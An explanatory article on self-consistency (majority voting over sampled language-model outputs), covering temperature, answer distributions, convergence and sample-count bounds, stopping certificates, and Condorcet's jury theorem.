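# Majority voting and self-consistency: how repeated sampling moves a language model toward its most common answer

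## What self-consistency voting is and what it counts

Self-consistency is a method for getting one answer from a language model by asking it the same question many times. A program samples complete outputs from the model, extracts the final answer from each, and returns the most common one. Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google Research introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) for arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic questions. It needs no answer key, second model or further training. The method only counts the model's own answers, so its success depends on how those answers are distributed, and the most common one can be wrong.

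### Why one prompt yields different answers

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and a separate rule then selects one. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares random sampling to throwing a dart at a line of length 1. The line is divided into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability, and the model writes the token whose piece the dart hits. A token with probability 0.45 may have the longest piece, but the dart will still miss it more than half the time. All later probabilities depend on the chosen token, so a plus sign in place of a minus sign near the start of a solution can change everything that follows. From here on, a *sample* means one complete output drawn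 this way.

*Temperature*, written *T*, changes the token probabilities before the sampler picks a token. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For example, three candidate tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 keep those probabilities at *T* = 1. At *T* = 0.5 they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at *T* = 2 roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As *T* falls towards zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. That limit is greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so every run gives the same text and voting has no effect. Many samplers also exclude unlikely tokens. Top-*k* sampling, for instance, keeps only the *k* most likely tokens at each step.

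Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, which doesn't always produce the model's most likely text. As Aboulalaâ points out, the text with the largest product of token probabilities can begin with a less likely token.

The texts sampled for self-consistency voting are mostly worked solutions. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples before the question, with the intermediate steps written out. Large models then wrote their own steps, called a chain of thought, before answering, and they solved more multi-step problems. In one illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After an example that showed only an answer, the model gave 27. After an example that included the working, it wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9. When the model wrote its reasoning after the answer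 instead, its accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. Wei and colleagues used greedy decoding and generated one text per question.

### The procedure

Wang and colleagues kept the prompts and replaced the single greedy text with many samples. In practice the method runs as follows.

1. Give the model the worked examples and the question.
2. Draw *m* samples independently, at a temperature above zero.
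3. Extract the final answer from each sample. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is".
4. Normalise the answers, so that different spellings of one answer count as the same.
5. Count, and return the answer with the most votes.

"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" includes a problem about a 60-mile bike trip that asks for the distance between two stops, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The greedy output subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sample computed 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gave 25. Both samples count as votes for 25, even though they reached it by different steps.

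If $a_i$ is the answer extracted from sample *i*, the rule is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a).$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$ equals 1 when sample *i* ends in answer *a* and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for *a*, and the arg max picks the answer with the most votes. The formula does not include the sample's reasoning text, $r_i$, which affects the count only by influencing the sample's answer.

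A sample that reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning therefore gets a full vote. Wang and colleagues show a sample that correctly says Albany, Georgia, is not the most populous Albany in the United States, but bases this on two slightly wrong population figures. Such cases are probably uncommon in arithmetic. Wei and colleagues read 50 outputs in which a model had correctly answered a word problem, and found two that had reached the answer by coincidence.

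Steps 3 and 4 can change the result. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, a preprint, re-scored stored outputs of a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 500 competition problems. Voting reached 54.92% accuracy with a parser that handles mathematical expressions. When they kept only the last boxed expression in each of the same outputs, 36.50% of the outputs had no usable answer and accuracy fell to 37.36%. Gui and colleagues normally leave invalid outputs out of the vote. Counting them all as votes for one shared wrong answer changed accuracy by at most 0.30 points where they were rare, but by up to 49.11 points in a collection where they made up more than a fifth of the outputs. Ties also need a rule. Gui and colleagues break them at random, while the system in *COMED* (2026) picks whichever tied answer appeared first.

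### The 2022 result

The best-known result is on GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, 1,000 of them for testing. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues assembled it at OpenAI and described it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Wang and colleagues gave Google's PaLM-540B, which has 540 billion parameters, the same eight worked examples that Wei and colleagues had written. They drew 40 samples per question at temperature 0.7, choosing each token from the 40 most likely, and averaged the results over ten runs. The model solved 56.5% of the problems with greedy decoding and 74.4% with majority voting.

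The gain was similar with different prompts. It was 17.5 and 16.4 points with two other sets of worked examples, compared with 17.9 in the main experiment. Weaker models gained less. LaMDA-137B went from 17.1% to 27.7%, and UL2, with 20 billion parameters, went from 4.1% to 7.3%. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that with newer models the gains level off early and accuracy sometimes declines at high sample counts.

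The baseline in these figures is greedy decoding rather than one random sample. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, UL2 scored 23.6% with greedy decoding and about 19.7% with a single sample, though the single-sample figure was noisy. Sampling can lower accuracy before voting raises it again, so the gain measured from one sample differs from the gain measured from greedy decoding.

### The answer distribution and its mode

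A vote count is an estimate of something. For a given prompt and temperature, each complete text has some probability of coming out of the sampler. Add up the probabilities of all the texts that end in answer *a*, and the total is the probability that a single sample will give *a*:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r, a \mid x),$$

where *x* is the prompt and *r* runs over every reasoning text that could precede the answer. These totals, one for each answer, form the *answer distribution*. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, define it in this way and call the answer with the highest total the majority answer. The name used here is the *modal answer*, or *mode*. No one can carry out the sum directly, because there are far too many possible texts. Sampling gets around this. An answer's share of the votes estimates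 its total probability, and with enough samples the vote settles on the mode, as a proposition in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) makes precise. This is the sense in which the vote "marginalises out" the reasoning, in Wang and colleagues' phrase.

The most common answer can differ from the one in the most probable text. Suppose that for some question, three reasoning texts each have probability 0.2 and end in answer A. A fourth has probability 0.3 and ends in B, and texts with other answers share the remaining 0.1. The most probable text ends in B, but A's three texts have a total probability of 0.6. In 40 samples, A will get 24 votes on average, B will get 12, and other answers will get 4, so A will usually win.

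The output of greedy decoding here depends on how the four texts begin, which the example doesn't specify. If the three A texts begin with the same token, that token has probability 0.6, so greedy decoding starts on an A text. If all four texts begin with different tokens, greedy decoding starts on the B text because its first token is the most likely.

Temperature can also change the mode. Take the version in which the texts diverge at the first token, and suppose that every later token is deterministic. At *T* = 1/3, the sampler cubes the probabilities before rescaling them. Each A text then has weight 0.008, so A has 0.024 in total, against 0.027 for B. B is now the modal answer, and more samples will only make the vote more certain to choose it. The answer distribution therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the sampling setting, and it makes little sense to speak of a model's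 most common answer without fixing all three.

Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) start from the same difference between texts and answers in their preprint *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*. They argue that a complete output mixes reasoning with a conclusion, so methods that favour likely complete outputs make different derivations of the same answer count against each other when their support should be added together. An experiment by Wang and colleagues is consistent with this argument. Besides the plain count, they tried weighting each vote by the probability of the whole text behind it. Likely texts then count twice, because they come up more often and each of their votes has more weight. The tally estimates a sum of squared probabilities, though only roughly because of the altered temperature. In the example above, A's lead over B would shrink from 2:1 to 4:3. On GSM8K with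 PaLM-540B, the weighted vote scored 59.9%, barely above greedy decoding. When they adjusted the probabilities for text length, the weights were nearly equal and accuracy returned to 74.1%.

### Voting and selection by a verifier

A program can score each sample and return the answer from the highest-scoring one instead of counting answers. The score that takes the least computation is the model's own probability for the text. Wang and colleagues tried this on an early GPT-3 model, and it improved results much less than voting did with the same number of samples. In the example, this method would return B as soon as the B text had been sampled once.

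Cobbe and colleagues trained a separate model, a *verifier*, to score solutions. They drew 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each by whether its final answer was correct, and trained the verifier to predict the label. For each test problem, they drew 100 new solutions and returned the one with the highest score. Later work usually calls this kind of selection best-of-N. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (2025) describes self-consistency as the same scheme with a vote count in place of a reward model's score.

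A verifier can pick out a correct answer that only one sample in a hundred reached, which a majority vote will almost never do. But the verifier needs labelled training data and makes errors of its own. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they sampled up to about 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. They attributed the fall to the search finding wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. They also tried taking a majority vote among the solutions the verifier ranked highest.

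Voting requires an automatic way to tell when two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters but harder for code. Two programs can do the same job with hardly a line in common, and, as Arzhantsev and colleagues note, exact matching would split the votes for a single solution.

### Plurality, and the assumption that errors scatter

Most papers call the procedure majority voting, which is slightly misleading. A *majority* is more than half of the votes, but self-consistency requires only a *plurality*, which is more votes than any other answer receives. With 40 samples, an answer can win with 12 votes if every other answer gets fewer. This difference is easy to overlook in analysis because researchers often reduce each vote to right or wrong. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) does this in its main analyses, but notes that deployed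 self-consistency counts the answers themselves and has no access to the truth.

Gui and colleagues show that a vote's accuracy can depend heavily on whether the wrong answers agree. A vote might use nine samples drawn at random from a stored set of 20, of which eight (40%) are correct. If the 12 wrong samples all give the same answer, the vote is correct 20.5% of the time. If they give 12 different answers, it is correct 97.8% of the time. The gap is smaller on real stored outputs but persists. Across 104 combinations of model and task, plurality accuracy was a median of 5.78 points higher than the rate at which correct answers won a strict majority.

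How well voting works depends heavily on how the wrong answers are distributed. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that a hard problem usually has several valid routes to its one correct answer, while mistaken routes are less likely to reach the same answer as each other. Their results don't isolate this effect. Voting beats greedy decoding whenever the most common answer is correct on more questions than the greedy answer is. That can happen when errors scatter, or when they cluster on a wrong answer that is still less common than the correct one. They did find that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, but such a correlation can hold even if most samples agree on the same mistake for some questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), a single-author preprint, directly tests the assumption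 that errors scatter.

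## How voting concentrates choice on the most common answer

Suppose a model answers a question with A 40% of the time, and with B and C 30% of the time each. A vote over 1,000 samples from the same model returns A almost every time. The vote only estimates which answer the model gives most often, and doesn't check whether that answer is correct.

From here on, *n* is the number of samples, *m* is the number of different answers the model can give, and *D* is the probability of the most likely answer minus that of the second most likely. *D* does not depend on which answer is correct.

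### Why the vote settles on the mode

In the preprint *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) give a short proof of convergence based on the law of large numbers. As *n* grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability. The number of possible answers is finite because, as *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* points out, outputs have a maximum length and draw on a finite vocabulary. So after enough samples, every share stays within *D*/2 of its probability. If the mode has probability *p*, its share is then above *p* − *D*/2. Every rival has a probability of at most *p* − *D*, so its share is below *p* − *D*/2. The mode therefore stays ahead however many samples follow.

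The proof requires a unique mode, which need not be correct, and independent samples from one fixed distribution. Samples are independent by design when a program sends the same prompt afresh each time, and Bay and Yearick also checked for independence in stored outputs. They compared five sessions in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, had answered each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times. A problem's success rate varied between sessions by little more than sampling noise, and the estimated correlation within a problem was about 0.0007.

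When two answers share the highest probability exactly, the difference between their vote counts is a random walk with no drift. The lead keeps changing hands, and each answer wins half the time however large *n* is. If *r* answers share the top probability, each wins with a probability that approaches 1/*r*. Exact ties are unlikely in a real model, but near-ties behave much the same way at any practical number of samples. With probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, a vote of 1,001 samples picks the more probable answer only about 52.5% of the time.

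Tied counts are more common than tied probabilities. Two answers with unequal probabilities can still receive the same number of votes, especially in a small sample. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports ties for first place in 7.5% of runs on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, and in 0.8% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option science questions. Its analysis breaks ties by choosing the answer with the lowest label, which can favour small numbers on AIME. Such a rule matters less as the number of votes grows, because ties become less likely.

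### How many votes it takes

The speed of convergence follows from comparing the mode with one rival at a time. Score each sample +1 if it gives the mode, −1 if it gives the rival, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the difference between the two probabilities, which is at least *D*. The rival can draw level only if the total of *n* scores is zero or less, and so at least *nD* below its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a sum of bounded, independent quantities strays that far, and here the limit is exp(−*nD*²/2). There are *m* − 1 rivals, and the chance that at least one of them catches up is no more than the sum of their separate chances:

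$$P(\text{vote} \neq \text{mode}) \le (m-1)\,e^{-nD^2/2}.$$

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, prove this bound together with several sharper ones, and describe the convergence itself as an extension of Condorcet's jury theorem to more than two answers. Solving for *n* shows that

$$n \ge \frac{2}{D^2}\ln\frac{m-1}{\varepsilon}$$

votes are enough to keep the error below ε, where "error" means returning something other than the mode. The number of answers matters only through its logarithm. The gap matters much more, since halving it quadruples the number of votes.

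A better proof cannot remove the dependence on 1/*D*². Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* that for some answer distributions, a vote with 1/*D*² samples or fewer still fails with a probability that does not shrink as *D* does. They compare this with best-of-N selection, which needs on the order of 1/*D* samples when the mode is correct and a scoring program always ranks it first, because the correct answer then has to appear only once. Voting needs more samples because it has to measure a difference between two frequencies.

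Hoeffding's inequality ignores how often the scores are zero, which makes the bound looser than it need be. A sharper bound uses the two probabilities themselves, *u* for the mode and *v* for the rival. For any positive *t*, the chance that the total score *S* is zero or less is at most the average of exp(−*tS*), because that quantity is at least 1 whenever *S* ≤ 0. The samples are independent, so

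$$P(S \le 0) \le \left(u e^{-t} + v e^{t} + 1 - u - v\right)^n.$$

The right-hand side is smallest when *e^t* equals √(*u*/*v*). The first two terms then add up to 2√(*uv*), and the bound becomes

$$P(S \le 0) \le \left(1 - (\sqrt{u}-\sqrt{v})^2\right)^n.$$

The error therefore falls exponentially, at a rate of −log(1 − (√*u* − √*v*)²) per vote. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan prove that this rate is exact in the long run when *v* is the probability of the strongest rival answer, so no bound can improve on the exponent.

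The next table applies both bounds to three answer distributions, for an error of 1%. All its entries are derived. The last column gives the exact binomial result for the 90/10 split and a normal approximation for the other two.

| Answer probabilities | Gap *D* | Votes by the simple bound | Votes by the tighter bound | Votes needed in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 10% | 0.80 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
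| 40%, 30%, 30% | 0.10 | 1,060 | about 740 | about 450 |
| 51%, 49% | 0.02 | about 23,000 | about 23,000 | about 13,500 |

For the 90/10 split, (√0.9 − √0.1)² is 0.4, so the tighter bound on the error is 0.6^*n*. This is just above 1% with nine votes and 0.6% with ten. For the 40/30/30 split, (√0.4 − √0.3)² is about 0.0072. With two rivals, the bound is 2 × 0.9928^*n*, which falls to 1% at about 740 votes. In these cases, the simple bound overstates the number of votes needed by a factor of up to three and the tighter bound by a factor of up to two, but both rank the cases correctly by the number of votes needed. A vote over 40 samples, as in the 2022 experiments, would almost always select the most common answer for the 90/10 split but would often miss it in the other two cases.

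The gap alone can mislead when probability is spread over many answers. Li and Long (2026) observe in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* that the tighter exponent is at least *D*²/(2(*u* + *v*)), which is far above *D*²/2 when *u* and *v* are both small. For example, a mode at 10% and a strongest rival at 5% have a gap of 0.05, the same as in a 52.5/47.5 split, but the exponent is about seven times as large. Most samples give other answers and add no noise to the comparison between these two, so the gap is much easier to detect than in the nearly even split.

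Bay and Yearick suggest a simpler way to estimate how quickly a vote stabilises. The number of samples needed is roughly on the order of the *effective number of answers*, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities. This works when one answer clearly leads but fails for close contests. The 51/49 split has about 2.0 effective answers and the 40/30/30 split about 2.9, yet the 51/49 split needs some thirty times as many votes.

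Temperature affects how quickly the vote settles by changing the same probabilities. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) tracked the accuracy of several models as votes accumulated at temperatures of 0.4 and 0.8. Accuracy settled more slowly at the higher temperature and more quickly for more accurate models. This is what the bounds would predict if extra randomness narrows the gap on most questions. But temperature also changed the accuracy at which the vote settled, because it changes the answer distribution, so a vote that settles faster may be settling on a different answer.

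### A vote compared with a power of the probabilities

Lowering the temperature raises token probabilities to a higher power. One can do the same to final answers by choosing answer *a* with probability proportional to its own probability raised to a power α, which corresponds to a temperature of 1/α. Increasing α favours the mode more strongly, as adding votes does. But a vote of *n* samples is not equivalent to choosing an answer at some lower temperature, as a derivation for two answers shows.

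Let the model give A with probability *p* and B with probability 1 − *p*. The odds of A are *p*/(1 − *p*), and raising both probabilities to the power α raises the odds to the power α. The *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds, are therefore multiplied by α, whatever *p* was. To test whether voting acts in the same way, take an odd number of votes and write *q* for the probability that A wins:

$$q = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

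Start near an even split. When this sum is differentiated with respect to *p*, neighbouring terms cancel and one remains:

$$\frac{dq}{dp} = n\binom{n-1}{(n-1)/2}\,[p(1-p)]^{(n-1)/2}.$$

At *p* = 1/2, Stirling's approximation for factorials turns this into about √(2*n*/π). When a probability is close to one half, its log-odds are about four times its distance from one half. This holds for both *p* and *q*, so the factor of four cancels and the vote multiplies the log-odds by about √(2*n*/π).

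The multiplier is different at the extremes, where it approaches (*n* + 1)/2. If *p* is tiny, then when A does win, it nearly always has the minimum of (*n* + 1)/2 votes, so *q* is approximately a constant times *p* raised to that power. As *p* approaches zero, the constant becomes negligible on the logarithmic scale, leaving the exponent as the multiplier. By symmetry, the same limit holds as *p* approaches 1.

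With 101 votes, the multiplier is therefore about 8 near an even split and approaches 51 at the extremes. These correspond to temperatures of about 0.12 and 0.02. Doubling the number of votes multiplies the first figure by about 1.4 but nearly doubles the second. Even five votes show the drift, as these exact values from the binomial formula make clear:

| Probability of A in one sample | Probability that A wins five votes | Multiplier of the log-odds | Equivalent temperature |
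|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 59.3% | 1.88 | 0.53 |
| 70% | 83.7% | 1.93 | 0.52 |
| 90% | 99.1% | 2.16 | 0.46 |
| 99% | 99.999% | 2.51 | 0.40 |
| 99.9% | 99.999999% | 2.67 | 0.37 |

No single temperature reproduces the whole column. A temperature that matches the vote on close questions is too mild on lopsided ones.

The temperature discussed so far applies to the choice between final answers. Lowering it raises each answer's probability to a power, which preserves their order and so never changes the mode. Lowering the token temperature can change the mode, as the earlier example with three texts for A and one for B showed. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan draw the same distinction for a training objective that rewards agreement among final answers. Its ideal solution raises each answer's probability to a power but keeps the same mix of reasoning texts behind each answer, whereas low-temperature decoding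 also changes the reasoning.

### Unanimous samples and marginal sharpening

A small change to the voting rule does produce an exact power. Draw *K* samples and return their answer only if all *K* agree. If they disagree, discard the whole batch and draw another. The derivation takes one line. The chance that all *K* samples give answer *a* is *p_a^K*, so among the batches that survive, *a* appears with probability

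$$\frac{p_a^K}{\sum_b p_b^K}.$$

With probabilities of 60% and 40%, keeping only unanimous batches of three returns the most common answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 64.8% for an ordinary majority of three. But only 28% of batches are unanimous, and that share falls quickly as batches get larger. For the 40/30/30 split, unanimous batches of ten return A about 90% of the time, but only about one batch in 8,600 is unanimous. A plurality vote reaches the same 90% with fewer than 200 samples, because the unanimity rule discards nearly all the information in the batches it rejects and a plurality vote counts every sample.

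Arzhantsev and colleagues take the powered answer distribution as a goal in its own right and call it *marginal sharpening*. With *P*(*a* | *x*) for the answer distribution, as before, the target is

$$p_\alpha(a \mid x) = \frac{P(a \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{a'} P(a' \mid x)^\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

As α grows without limit, the target puts all its probability on the most common answer, and self-consistency approaches the same result as votes are added. In that sense, Arzhantsev and colleagues describe marginal sharpening as a soft version of self-consistency. The two methods differ before that limit, because no single value of α matches a finite vote between two answers. Power sampling also has a different target, since it applies the power to whole texts, including the reasoning.

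For a whole-number power *K*, the formula has a useful expansion. Split each output into a reasoning text *z* and an answer *a*, and let π(*a* | *x*, *z*) be the probability that the model gives answer *a* after writing *z*. Then

$$P(a \mid x)^K = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{K} \pi(a \mid x, z_i)\right],$$

where the average runs over *K* independently sampled reasoning texts. The product is the chance that all *K* texts would lead to answer *a*, so this is the unanimity rule again, with probabilities in place of sampled answers and no batches to discard.

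A small example confirms the identity. Suppose a model writes one of two reasoning texts with equal probability. It answers A with probability 0.9 after the first text and 0.2 after the second, and otherwise answers B. The total probability of A is 0.55, and its square is 0.3025. The four equally likely pairs of texts give products of 0.81, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.04, which also average 0.3025. The same calculation for B gives 0.2025. Squaring both probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 therefore raises A from 55% to about 60%.

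The practical algorithm samples several groups of *K* reasoning texts and then writes a single answer, token by token. At each step, it takes the probabilities the model gives each possible next token after each text in a group and multiplies them, so a token scores high if it is likely after every text. Groups whose texts fit the answer written so far get more weight. The algorithm avoids having to decide when two finished answers are the same, which is the obstacle to voting on code. It is approximate because an exact calculation would have to account for every way the answer could continue.

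### A choice that has no correct answer

These derivations don't assume that any answer is correct, so they also apply to questions with no correct answer. For example, if many people ask a model which of two equally good restaurants to visit, and single samples name the first one 55% of the time, about 550 of every 1,000 people hear the first name and 450 hear the second. If the system instead takes 101 samples for each person and returns the majority answer, about 84% of people hear the first name, according to the binomial formula. With 1,001 samples per person, about 99.9% do, so a slight preference in single samples becomes a nearly fixed answer.

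Rare choices disappear sooner. If the model names the second restaurant only 10% of the time, a majority vote of five samples returns it 0.86% of the time, so about 9 people in 1,000 hear of it instead of 100. Self-consistency usually uses more than five samples.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan defend the mode as the best prediction of the model's next sampled answer when all wrong predictions are equally bad. Predicting the first restaurant, for example, is right 55% of the time. But predicting a choice is a different task from making one. Someone who wants recommendations to vary as the model's single samples do should take one sample, because voting removes that variation.

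### Knowing when to stop

The error bounds would determine how many samples to draw if the answer probabilities were known in advance. In practice, a system has only the votes so far, and stopping early on easy questions would save samples. A common shortcut is to stop once one answer leads by a fixed number of votes. Li and Long tested a version that stops at a lead of three, or after nine samples at most, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on grade-school word problems. It matched the accuracy of a fixed vote of 17 on problems held back for testing. Its expected token use was far lower, with a guaranteed ceiling of 1,755 tokens per question, compared with 5,458 for the fixed vote.

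Such a rule saves computation, but it doesn't measure how much confidence the leading answer deserves. If two answers have exactly equal probabilities and there is no cap on samples, the difference in their votes varies at random until one leads by three, which takes nine samples on average. The rule therefore always stops with an apparent winner. An error bound for a fixed number of samples doesn't apply, because the rule checks the votes repeatedly and stops as soon as one answer is far enough ahead.

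Statisticians handle the problem by treating evidence as a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each sample, bets that the next vote will go to the leading answer rather than to a rival. If the leader is no more probable than the rival, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the gambler should not expect to gain. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, in that case, the chance that the gambler's money *ever* reaches 1/ε units is at most ε, a result known as Ville's inequality. *Realized versus Population Reliability*, a preprint (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026), presents the argument this way for language models. Because the inequality covers all times at once, the gambler can look after every vote and stop at will. Such guarantees are called *anytime-valid*.

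Cordero-Encinar and Duncan built the *Martingale Majority Certificate* on this principle. Before each new sample, the program notes the current leader and runner-up. It then places two bets on the leader, one against the runner-up and one against all the remaining answers combined. In the first bet, a vote for the leader multiplies the money by 2θ and a vote for the runner-up multiplies it by 2(1 − θ), where θ is a number above one half. Votes for other answers leave it unchanged. The second bet works the same way, with the remaining answers in place of the runner-up. Sampling stops when the money in both bets has reached 1/ε. If the budget runs out first, the program returns the leader without a certificate.

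With θ = 0.8, for example, each vote for the leader multiplies the money by 1.6. At ε = 0.05 the target is 20 units, which seven votes in a row for the same answer would reach. The published method averages over many values of θ or adjusts it as votes arrive. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan approximate the expected number of samples as 2(*u* + *v*)/(*u* − *v*)² × ln(1/ε). For the 40/30/30 split at ε = 0.01, this gives about 645, the same order of magnitude as the earlier bounds.

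The savings in their experiments were modest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from 2024, answered 500 competition problems with a limit of 100 samples each. At ε = 0.1, sampling with the certificate used an average of 74.9 samples per problem, and accuracy was 62.2%, the same as with all 100. A smaller version of the model averaged 86.5 samples. Raising ε to 0.4, a very lax standard, saved only a few more samples. On many problems, the leading answers evidently had too similar a share of the votes to certify a winner within the limit.

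The method combines the remaining answers into one opponent so that the program doesn't have to test each of them, but this can make certification impossible. If the mode has 20%, the runner-up 10%, and hundreds of rare answers share the other 70%, the mode will lose the second bet, against the combined answers, in the long run. A more general version reduces this problem by testing several runners-up individually. The leader can also change during a run while the money carries over. The formal theorem covers cases in which the leader is never truly ahead of its opponent at any round. It doesn't directly cover a run in which one answer builds up the winnings and another is leading when sampling stops.

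Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, avoid the second difficulty by fixing the answer under test before the votes come in, for instance from a separate first batch. Their procedure, also called CITE, then asks whether that answer is the unique mode. It doesn't need a list of possible answers, which matters because a model can always produce one that nobody has seen yet. CITE stops when the votes meet two conditions:

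1. A bet on the chosen answer against its strongest observed rival has reached 3/ε.
2. A lower limit on the chosen answer's probability is above an upper limit on the probability of any answer that has not yet appeared.

The second condition rules out the possibility that the most probable answer has not yet appeared. An answer with probability *w* is missing from all *n* samples with probability (1 − *w*)^*n*, so a common answer is unlikely to remain unseen after many samples. At ε = 0.05, CITE's upper limit on the probability of any unseen answer is about 24% after 20 samples and 6.6% after 100. The bet and the two limits each fail with probability at most ε/3, so the total chance of a false certificate stays below ε.

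Ota and colleagues prove that the expected stopping time depends on the gap and the probability of the chosen answer, with no term for the number of possible answers, unlike the simpler bounds, which include a factor of *m* − 1. They also prove that no procedure with the same guarantee can do much better, except perhaps when the mode has a very small probability.

### What a certificate of the mode leaves open

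Both methods assume independent samples for one prompt, and a certificate can mean something different when the samples aren't independent. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe consider samples that all continue from the same sampled opening. More continuations show which answer is most common after that opening, but not which is most common across all the openings the model might have written. Finding the most common answer overall requires sampling new openings.

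Treating certificates for single questions as evidence of a model's general reliability is a similar mistake. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe sampled Claude Haiku 4.5 on AIME problems and tested the demanding condition that the chosen answer has more than half of the probability. Averaged over the problems, the chosen answer had less than half, but the single-question test still succeeded on 24% of them. Those results may all be correct for the individual questions, but they don't support a claim that the model is consistent on AIME in general.

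A valid certificate for one question doesn't show that the answer is correct, because the procedure receives no information about correctness. If the mode is a wrong answer, the votes follow the same distribution as they would for a right answer with the same probabilities, and the gambler's money grows just as fast. Li and Long prove the matching bound. When a wrong answer leads the correct one by a gap γ, the chance that a vote over *n* samples returns the correct answer is at most exp(−*n*γ²/2), so taking more samples makes a wrong result more certain.

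On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Li and Long took nine samples per problem and found that a wrong answer received more votes than the correct one on 28.4% of problems for gpt-4.1-mini and 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A single wrong answer received at least six of the nine votes on 6.2% and 11.8% of problems, respectively. Ota and colleagues motivate their method with emergency-room triage, where a model's score could determine how soon a patient sees a doctor. A certificate there would limit the chance of misidentifying the model's usual score, but not the chance that the usual score is wrong for the patient.

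A guarantee about correctness requires questions with known answers. Li and Long run the whole voting procedure on a labelled set and use the results to bound its error rate on new questions of the same kind. The bound holds even if someone chose the number of votes after looking at the results. For gpt-4.1-mini with five votes on GSM8K, 659 labelled problems gave a guaranteed error rate of at most 10.9%, at 95% confidence, and the observed rate on the other 660 problems was 3.9%. On MATH-500, 250 labelled problems gave a weaker guarantee of at most 47.0%, and the observed rate was 29.6%. These figures apply to the average question from the same source, so they can't be used to tell which questions the vote gets wrong.

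## When the most common answer is the correct one: Condorcet's conditions

The oldest conditions under which a vote favours the truth come from the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 essay on the probability of majority decisions. His jury theorem is about people choosing between two options. Most of it carries over to language models, but the condition most likely to fail is different for models than for people.

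### Condorcet's theorem

Suppose *n* people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and *n* is odd so that ties cannot happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states Condorcet's two premises in modern form:

1. Each voter is correct with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half. This is the competence premise.
2. The voters are correct or incorrect independently of each other.

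The probability that the majority is correct is then

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The theorem says that *P_n* rises as *n* grows and approaches 1. The second part is the convergence already described, because with *p* above one half the correct answer is the mode. For the first part, Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, give a short proof that adds two voters at a time. Two new votes can change the result only if the existing lead is a single vote. If the wrong answer leads by one, both newcomers must be right to overturn it. If the correct answer leads by one, both must be wrong. Subtracting the probability of the second event from that of the first gives

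$$P_{n+2} - P_n = \binom{n}{(n-1)/2}\,[p(1-p)]^{(n+1)/2}\,(2p-1).$$

Every factor on the right is positive except possibly the last, 2*p* − 1, so its sign determines whether two more votes help. Because that sign doesn't depend on group size, each added pair of votes makes the majority more accurate when voters are right more than half the time, and less accurate when they are wrong more than half the time. The next table applies the formula to both cases.

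| Votes | Majority correct, *p* = 0.6 | Majority correct, *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| 51 | 92.6% | 7.4% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 2.1% |
| 301 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

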